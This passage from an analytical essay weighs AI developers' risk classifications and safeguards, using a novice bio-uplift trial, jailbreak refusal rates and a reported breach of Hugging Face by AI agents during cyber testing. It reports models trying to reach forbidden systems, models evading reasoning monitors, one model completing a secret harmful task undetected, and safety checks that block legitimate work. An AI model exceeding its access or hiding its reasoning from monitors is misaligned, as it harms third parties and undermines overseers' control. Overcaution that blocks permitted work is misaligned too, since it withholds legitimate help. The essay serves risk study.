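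With Opus 5.5, Anthropic partly separated the safeguards from the verdict. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that the model is below CB-2 but has broader safeguards than Opus 5, which also restrict biology research that could be used for harm as well as good. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic considers much weaker at developing novel weapons, kept the narrower safeguards of Opus 5. So did Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026. These models all have the same two verdicts, so a scenario tree that includes only the verdicts would miss the difference in what users can do.

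### A trial with novices

The precaution about known biological weapons depends partly on whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The trial that Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict tested this by randomly assigning 153 novices to work with or without AI models from mid-2025, the generation of ChatGPT agent. Four participants with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent).

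Nine successes are too few to rule out a doubling of the success rate. The result is about two and a half times as likely if AI makes no difference as if AI doubles the rate. Someone who thought those two possibilities equally likely beforehand should now put the chance of a doubling at 29 per cent. This is evidence against a large effect, but a developer whose break-even chance is 17 per cent, as in the Astra example, would still take precautions.

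A later analysis estimated that AI multiplied success at each task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The low end would mean that AI hinders novices. If an attacker had to complete three such tasks, and AI had the same effect on each, the overall multiplier would be 2.7 at the central estimate, 0.4 at the low end and 18 at the high end. (This works only if success without AI is rare enough to leave room for such an increase.)

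The trial also differs from the situation OpenAI was worried about. The specialists who tested ChatGPT agent thought the real threat was an ingenious, persistent novice, and an average participant in the trial may be less inventive or give up sooner. Completing laboratory tasks is also only part of causing severe harm. An AI that makes no difference to those tasks could still help with planning, and other obstacles might remain even if it helps a lot in the laboratory.

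The result also cannot be applied to the much more capable models of late 2026. A developer could repeat the trial with a newer model and more people, but it has less reason to do so once the safeguards are in place. Anthropic similarly says in the Opus 5 system card that exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less when the protections already exist.

### Harm before release

The scenario tree for Astra begins with the decision to release, but a model can cause harm before then. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' cyber abilities. No customer was involved, and withholding the models from release would not have prevented the break-in.

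Astra took no part in the breach, but the lesson applied to it. OpenAI now distinguishes misuse by customers from unauthorised actions by the model, and recognises that such actions can do harm during development as well as after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that a model with Astra's abilities requires safeguards even for internal use. The company now monitors all internal work in which the model uses tools, and requires the model to pass alignment tests before employees can use it.

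Suppose that testing and training carry an expected harm of 1 unit. Adding this harm to all three columns of the table doesn't change their order, but holding the model is now worth −1 instead of 0. The developer can also stop the internal work until it is safer, an option the first tree left out. OpenAI did this after the breach, pausing some of its most advanced training for two weeks and holding back a larger training run until 28 August. OpenAI describes the "great cost and delays" of securing its research systems, so this option has drawbacks too.

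Holding a model back for a long time could increase the danger if the developer spends that time testing it in poorly secured conditions. Developers often switch off safeguards during tests so that they don't underestimate what a model can do. This is a conservative way to measure capability, but it exposes the outside world to a less restrained model if the test environment leaks. Based on tests it ran after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its customers' models at the time would have prevented it.

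In August, Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk that its models cause catastrophic harm through unintended behaviour, from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recently disclosed incidents in cyber testing. A scenario tree that starts at release leaves out testing, so it would have given no reason for this change.

### Cautious about capability, confident about safeguards

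One objection to precautionary classification is that it overstates danger and withholds benefits. The novice trial gives this some support, and OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks unrelated to security. A defender who can't use the model may miss a flaw that an attacker later finds. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI expected powerful cyber abilities to spread quickly. If they do, restrictions on one company's model will mainly affect the people who obey them.

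Supporters think precautionary safeguards are worth their drawbacks. *Risky Business*, by NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without strong safeguards. These arguments are about adding safeguards, which usually means some lost convenience if they turn out to be unnecessary. The same arguments would need more evidence to justify withholding a model altogether.

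The opposite objection is that a developer can be cautious about what a model can do but optimistic about its safeguards. If a forecast puts the chance of dangerous capability at twice its true value and the chance that safeguards fail at a fifth of its true value, the estimated risk is 40 per cent of the true risk. A margin on one factor doesn't compensate for an error in another, as the reactor studies found when links between failures were left out. The post on ChatGPT agent objects that outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has met its own security standard.

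OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Encouragingly, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cyber requests in tests with prompts designed to get round its restrictions, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure could be much lower, because attempts are not independent and OpenAI has other defences, such as filters and checks on suspicious accounts.

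Tests of Astra's own conduct could similarly miss rare failures. In an OpenAI test based on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach forbidden systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. A model that makes no such attempt in 100 independent runs could still have a true rate of about 3 per cent, which would matter for a system that carries out millions of tasks. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

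One of the safeguards has also become weaker. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Anthropic found a similar weakness in a test where the monitor couldn't see the model's reasoning. Opus 5.5 completed a secret harmful task without being caught 49 per cent of the time. In both cases the models were following testers' instructions, so the results don't show how likely they are to evade monitors without being told to.

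Astra refuses harmful requests more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol but is harder to monitor, so a forecaster should re-estimate the chance that safeguards fail for each new model. OpenAI accepts that it will have to do more for the models after Astra, including providing stronger evidence of aligned behaviour and being willing to slow down when its protections are not sufficient.
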